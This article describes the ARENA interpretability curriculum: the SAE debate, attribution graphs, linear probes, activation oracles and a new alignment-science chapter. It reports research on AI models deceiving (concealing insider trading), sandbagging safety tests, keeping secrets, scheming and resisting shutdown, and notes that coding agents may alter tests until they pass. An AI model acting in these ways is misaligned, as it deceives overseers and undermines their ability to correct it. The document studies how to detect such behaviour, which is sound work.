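Sam Marks, who had used SAE latents to find circuits, thought the experiment instead tested whether relying on a few sensible concepts helps a classifier. He thought even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise better than a linear probe, and that a negative result would count against interpretability in general. Another commenter noted that the comparison favoured the probe, which gets all the information in the activation, while the SAE's latents contain less. The model might also use a concept slightly different from the dataset's "harmful intent", in which case the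 SAE could describe the model correctly and still do worse than the probe.

Marks saw more promise in problems where nobody has the data to train a suitable probe. For example, if a classifier that predicts people's professions from biographies has learned to rely on gender, a researcher can find and switch off the latents about gender without any examples labelled by gender. Even here, simply deleting gendered words worked well, and Marks said this had weakened his confidence that switching off latents would succeed on harder cases.

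DeepMind's researchers conceded some of this in their replies. They said the decision hadn't rested on one experiment, since SAEs had also disappointed on other tasks, their latents had known flaws, and the successes seemed few and contrived. One of the researchers compared SAEs to clustering, as a way to suggest hypotheses rather than discover a model's "true" concepts. I find nothing in the exchange to support the original hope of a complete and accurate list of concepts, but the case for SAEs as a source of hypotheses still stands.

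### One set becomes two

ARENA kept its SAE exercises after these results and extended them. In February 2026 it split the large practical set in two. Set 1.3.3 now covers single SAEs and how to use them, and 1.4.2 covers circuits, with new exercises on attribution graphs in its second half. McDougall said the reason for the split was that the old set was very long. He didn't say whether the negative results had affected his choices. ARENA also kept the theoretical set, which a learner in Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* was working through in 2026 as set 1.5.4.

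An attribution graph maps the steps a model takes to produce its next token on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. The paper appeared the day after DeepMind's negative results and also lists McDougall as an author. ARENA's exercises on the method followed eleven months later, compared with eight weeks for the first SAE exercises.

In one example, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through latents for outputting that word's first letter, and all three lead to a latent for outputting "DAG".

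To build such a graph, Ameisen and colleagues:

1. Replace the MLPs with transcoders and record which latents are active at each position. They add back whatever the transcoders get wrong, as separate "error" nodes, so that the output exactly matches the original model's.
2. Freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors that the model uses to normalise its activations. All the direct connections between latents are now linear.
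3. Run a backward pass from each latent or output logit to find its gradient with respect to every earlier node.
4. Multiply each gradient by the activation of the earlier latent to get the strength of the connection.

In symbols, the connection from latent s to latent t is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t),

where a is the activation and w the gradient. If one latent has activation 2 and gradient 0.3, and another has activation 1 and gradient −0.1, they contribute 0.6 and −0.1. Adding up every incoming connection gives the input to t exactly, before its activation function.

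Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the graph needs pruning. The pruning code keeps the nodes and connections that most influence the output, either directly or through other nodes. With Ameisen and colleagues' default settings, this removes about nine-tenths of the nodes but reduces the amount of behaviour explained by only 20%. Hundreds of nodes may remain.

ARENA's students first write the hooks, backward passes and pruning themselves, without a specialised library. They then use circuit-tracer, an open-source library that computes and displays these graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters. It lets them combine related latents into "supernodes" and change a latent to see whether the output responds as the graph predicts. Having students write the code first should avoid the 2023 complaint about ready-made libraries.

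Those tests matter because a graph can reach the right output through the wrong steps. Without the error corrections, Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement for their 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. The corrections make the outputs match, but the two models may still work differently. When Ameisen and colleagues altered latents, the effects mostly agreed with their graphs.

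Despite DeepMind's doubts, its researchers took part in this work. Nanda and McDougall joined Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues in a 2025 project that replicated and extended attribution graphs, with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. In December 2025, McDougall also helped announce Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the SAE collection that had performed worse than linear probes.

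The graphs show what information a head moves between positions, but because attention is frozen, they don't show why the head attends to one position rather than another. Students work this out for induction heads on the compulsory days. In 2026, Neuronpedia launched a tool from the research group OpenMOSS that adds attention to the graphs.

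## The 2026 reorganisation and the new learning site

In late February 2026, McDougall announced eight new exercise sets, part of what ARENA called the biggest expansion of its material so far. Three went into Chapter 1: linear probes, activation oracles and attribution graphs. The other five made up a new Chapter 4, "Alignment Science". The seventh run had ended on 6 February, so ARENA 8.0 participants, in May and June, were the first to use the new sets in London.

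McDougall also rearranged Chapter 1. In August 2026, Classmethod listed twelve sets in five groups:

| Group | Exercise sets | New in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Transformers from Scratch | |
| 1.2 | Intro to Mech Interp | |
| 1.3 Probing & Representations | Linear Probes; Function Vectors & Model Steering; Interpretability with SAEs; Activation Oracles | Linear probes and activation oracles |
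| 1.4 Circuits | Indirect Object Identification; SAE Circuits | Attribution graphs, in the second half of SAE Circuits |
| 1.5 | Balanced Bracket Classifier; Grokking & Modular Arithmetic; OthelloGPT; Superposition & SAEs | |

The reorganisation kept all the older sets. Group 1.5 contains the ones on small networks, including the exercises on brackets, modular arithmetic and superposition that ARENA already offered in 2023. McDougall recommends building a transformer (1.1) before starting any of the new sets and says 1.2 helps with some of them. Otherwise, learners can start anywhere.

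### Linear probes get their own set

ARENA had already named probes as a topic of its fourth and fifth runs, and learners also use them on OthelloGPT. *Linear vs Non-linear Probes for Interpretability* explains that this network seems to record a square as "mine" or "theirs", depending on whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. In the new set, which is about probing itself, learners reproduce two papers and then compare different probe designs.

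The first paper is about whether a language model represents truth in the same way across different subjects. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". With activation patching, they found that the activations over the end of a statement, including its full stop, affected whether the model judged it true. They then built a probe from the averages of those activations:

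θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(x) = σ(θᵀx).

Here μ⁺ is the average activation for true statements, μ⁻ the average for false ones, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A statement counts as true if its value is above 0.5. Training the probe only requires computing the two averages.

The usual alternative, logistic regression, finds the direction that best separates the examples, which may differ from the direction in which the model represents truth. Suppose activations have two dimensions, truth adds (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and some unrelated property adds (2, 2) or (−2, −2). The unrelated property averages out, so the difference of means is (2, 0), which points along the truth direction. But it classifies badly because, for example, a true statement with the negative property is at (−1, −2), on the false side. The direction (1, −1) separates the examples perfectly because it cancels the unrelated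 property, and logistic regression would find it. To classify new data of the same kind, Marks and Tegmark correct the difference of means with the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which makes nearly the same adjustment.

In the larger LLaMA 2 models, probes trained on one subject also worked well on others. For example, probes trained on statements comparing numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Training on statements together with their opposites generally helped, probably because it stopped probes from relying on associations such as the one between "Paris" and "France".

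Marks and Tegmark then added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. They scored the change in the model's "TRUE" or "FALSE" answers on the same scale as recovery in activation patching. A score of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones "TRUE", or the reverse. The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter model on the Spanish statements.

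| Data used to find the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The methods classified these statements about equally well, so comparing accuracy alone would not have shown the difference between them. The direction in the last row came from text with no truth value, and as a classifier it did worse than chance on some of the datasets. It still changed the model's answers, perhaps because true statements about Spanish words also tend to be likely text, so an effect on the answers doesn't by itself show that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark tested only LLaMA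 2. They used only uncontroversial facts, so their probes may detect what people commonly believe rather than what is true.

A model can also say something false without lying. In the second paper, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), researchers at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research trained probes on examples of honest and deceptive behaviour by Llama 3.3 70B. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety tests. Given one deceptive and one honest response, a probe scored the deceptive one higher 96–99.9% of the time. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. But that threshold would also produce about 10,000 false alarms per million honest responses, and the researchers concluded that the probes were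 not yet a robust defence.

The set ends with other designs, including the attention probes described in EleutherAI's *Attention Probes*. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each position in the text, instead of reading a single position as a simple probe does. This should help when the relevant words could be anywhere in a response.

*ARENA chapter 1.3.1 · Linear Probes*, an unofficial study guide, describes the set as first reading a concept from the activations, then intervening on it to see whether the answer changes. *Linear vs Non-linear Probes for Interpretability* suggests also training the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the model. If the probe still works there, its accuracy is weak evidence of what the original model learned.

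### Asking a model about activations

A probe can be used to answer only one question, and someone must first collect labelled examples to train it. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) introduced general-purpose versions in December, about two months before ARENA released its exercises on them.

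To use one, a researcher writes a prompt with the layer number, a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and then the question, such as "Is this positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the code changes its activation h at each placeholder to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where v is the activation from the model under study and ‖·‖ means length. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the code adds a vector of length 10 that points in the direction of v. This keeps activations from different layers and sources at a usable size.

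Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. For an 8-billion-parameter model, training took only 10 hours on one high-end GPU.

They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. On another test, with instructions hidden in an encoded string, the figures were 59% and 52%. On two of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracles also did at least as well as methods that only prompt the model. But the oracle was still usually wrong about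 the secret word, and a user who doesn't already know the secret can't easily tell which answers to trust.

*Building Better Activation Oracles (2026)* reports that oracles hallucinate and give vague answers, and that researchers have no way to verify that an answer reflects the activations. An oracle may also reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, in which case the researcher could have learned the same thing by reading the text. The paper proposes improving the conversational training data, using activations from several layers at once and injecting them more strongly.

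ARENA's exercises mostly follow the demonstration notebook published with the method, with two additions. In one, learners take activations from models whose narrow training made them misbehave more generally, and question the oracle about them to work out what the training changed. In the other, they write the notebook's main function, `run_oracle`, starting with only the base model and a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that turns the model into an oracle. They build the prompt, find the placeholders, and write the hook that inserts the activations while the model runs. McDougall included this exercise so that learners would understand how the method works and not just call the function.

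### Interpretability outside the interpretability chapter

Three of the five sets in Chapter 4 also use interpretability methods:

- **Emergent misalignment.** Training a model on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Learners study small models with this problem, partly by steering them.
- **Reasoning models.** Learners replace one step of a model's written reasoning and see how the rest changes. They also examine and alter its attention patterns.
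- **Persona vectors.** Learners find directions in the activations that correspond to character traits, and limit how far a model can drift from its usual assistant persona.

McDougall took the name "Alignment Science" from an Anthropic blog, and three of the chapter's sets draw directly on work published there. The other two sets cover case studies of misbehaviour, such as resisting shutdown, and AI agents that investigate other models. McDougall didn't explain why he put each set where he did, but the division makes sense. Most of Chapter 1 teaches a method or a way of analysing a model, while Chapter 4 starts with a worrying behaviour and uses whatever helps to explain it, often including experiments that don't look inside the model.

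The in-person programme separates the chapters less strictly. In its call for the ninth run, ARENA said that the interpretability week would also cover alignment science, including work on reasoning models and on models deliberately trained to have a flaw.

### "Pragmatic interpretability"

The same call listed eight topics for the week. Six of them, including building GPT-2 and steering vectors, had also been among the seven topics in the ARENA 3.0 call. The other two, linear probes and "pragmatic interpretability", were new, and superposition was no longer listed.

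ARENA was still teaching superposition. The subject still has its own exercise set, ARENA covered it in the eighth run, and the ninth call's answers to common questions still mention it as an option. In those answers ARENA also promises exercises on discovering latent knowledge, as it did in the 2023 call, so it may not have updated them. The topic list leaves out activation oracles and attribution graphs as well as superposition, so it is better evidence of what the organisers wanted to advertise than of everything they taught.

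The phrase "Pragmatic Interpretability" comes from a debate about what the field should try to do, and no exercise set has it as a title. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including McDougall, published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They argued that researchers should start with a problem that matters for making advanced AI safe, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try simple methods before complicated ones. The team's SAE results fit this argument well, because a linear probe had beaten the much more elaborate SAEs.

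Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that understanding a model's mechanisms matters most when its behaviour can't settle a question, such as whether it is scheming, because it would behave well either way. He also wanted knowledge that would still apply to future systems, which may differ a lot from today's. He thought the ambitious approach was making progress, and pointed to OpenAI's work on networks with few connections, whose circuits are easier to trace.

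Gao's first point is a problem for pragmatic work, because measuring success on a task requires cases where somebody already knows the answer. Apollo's probes, for example, were trained on labelled examples of deception, so they might miss a model that deceives in an unfamiliar way. But nobody has completely reverse-engineered a large language model, so the ambitious approach can't currently rule out such deception either. ARENA's chapter covers both approaches, with probes and oracles in group 1.3 and circuits in 1.4.

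### How participants rated the week

ARENA surveyed participants before and after each run. They rated their confidence in mechanistic interpretability out of 10, named their favourite part of the programme, and estimated how long the week's material would have taken them alone.

| Run | Confidence before and after | Chose this week as favourite | Estimated time to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|
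| 5.0 (April–May 2025) | 3.4 → 6.1 | 8 of 28 | 3.1 weeks |
| 7.0 (January–February 2026) | 3.7 → 7.0 | 15 of 29 | 3.2 weeks |
| 8.0 (May–June 2026) | 3.7 → 6.3 | 9 of 26 | 2.4 weeks |

ARENA 6.0, which ARENA ran in September 2025 with 27 participants, had an estimate of 3.5 weeks.

Participants' gain in confidence in interpretability fell from 3.3 points in the seventh run to 2.6 in the eighth, the first with the new material. The gain stayed at 3.0 in reinforcement learning and rose slightly in evaluations, so a less confident group doesn't fully explain the drop. Pacing may have contributed, since several participants in the eighth run found the interpretability week more intense than the other weeks, and some reported getting through only about half of the intended material. The seventh run may also just have been unusually good, as the eighth run's gain was close to the fifth run's 2.7.

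Feedback on the new sets was positive, although some of the Chapter 4 sets took longer than a day. One participant asked whether ARENA should put less emphasis on mechanistic interpretability as the industry's priorities change. The interpretability week was still the most popular part of the programme.

### One set of files, a new website

From 2023, ARENA published its exercises as Streamlit pages, which learners read in a browser, and as Google Colab notebooks, which run code on Google's machines. ARENA's software generates the Streamlit page, the notebooks and the solutions for each exercise set from one master Python file. Anyone correcting an exercise edits only that file, so the page and the notebooks stay consistent.

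In 2026, ARENA replaced the separate Streamlit pages for each chapter with one learning site. The site builds its pages from the exercise files in the same ARENA_3.0 repository, so people who download the code work much as before. The old pages remain online so that existing links still work, but ARENA no longer updates them.

The site's two main additions are a course planner and a sidebar. The planner produces a weekly and daily schedule based on a learner's preferences. The sidebar lets learners select parts of the material and ask a language model about them, or download the text to use with another model. ARENA also plans to add user accounts and progress tracking, which would help people studying alone more than those in London, who have teaching assistants.

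Colab is still the easiest way to start, since it needs no installation. Classmethod's writer installed the requirements by hand on a Mac and found that this left out two libraries needed for the SAE exercises. They also warned that the parts using larger models such as Gemma may need more memory than a laptop has.

### From no Copilot to using AI freely

ARENA used to advise learners to complete the exercises without GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. McDougall thought some details, such as the exact matrix multiplications in attention, were worth working out by hand. With the 2026 release, he largely reversed this advice. He still sees some value in the old approach, but now leans towards recommending that more people use language models to move through the material quickly and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile.

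That raises the question of why anyone should use a course at all, when a coding agent such as Claude Code can read a paper and reproduce its experiments. McDougall gave four reasons:

1. **Reliability.** He has tested the notebooks, so learners shouldn't lose time to broken imports, outdated libraries or models that are no longer available.
2. **Teaching.** The exercises introduce ideas in a deliberate order, with explanations and with tests that show what each function should do.
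3. **Context.** They explain why a method matters and how it relates to other exercises and papers.
4. **Scepticism.** They show how experiments can go wrong. In the set on emergent misalignment, learners get a steering experiment that has failed and have to find out why.

The first advantage needs constant upkeep, as the missing SAE libraries suggest, and agents can fix many such problems themselves. The last advantage is probably the most durable. McDougall points out that an agent asked to keep improving its code may change the tests until they pass, and a learner who has never seen a convincing result turn out to be wrong may not notice.

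Classmethod's writer worked through the exercises with Claude Code, asking it why a solution was correct and running extra experiments when a question went beyond the course. Agentic coding was among the topics that participants in the eighth run most often asked ARENA to add.
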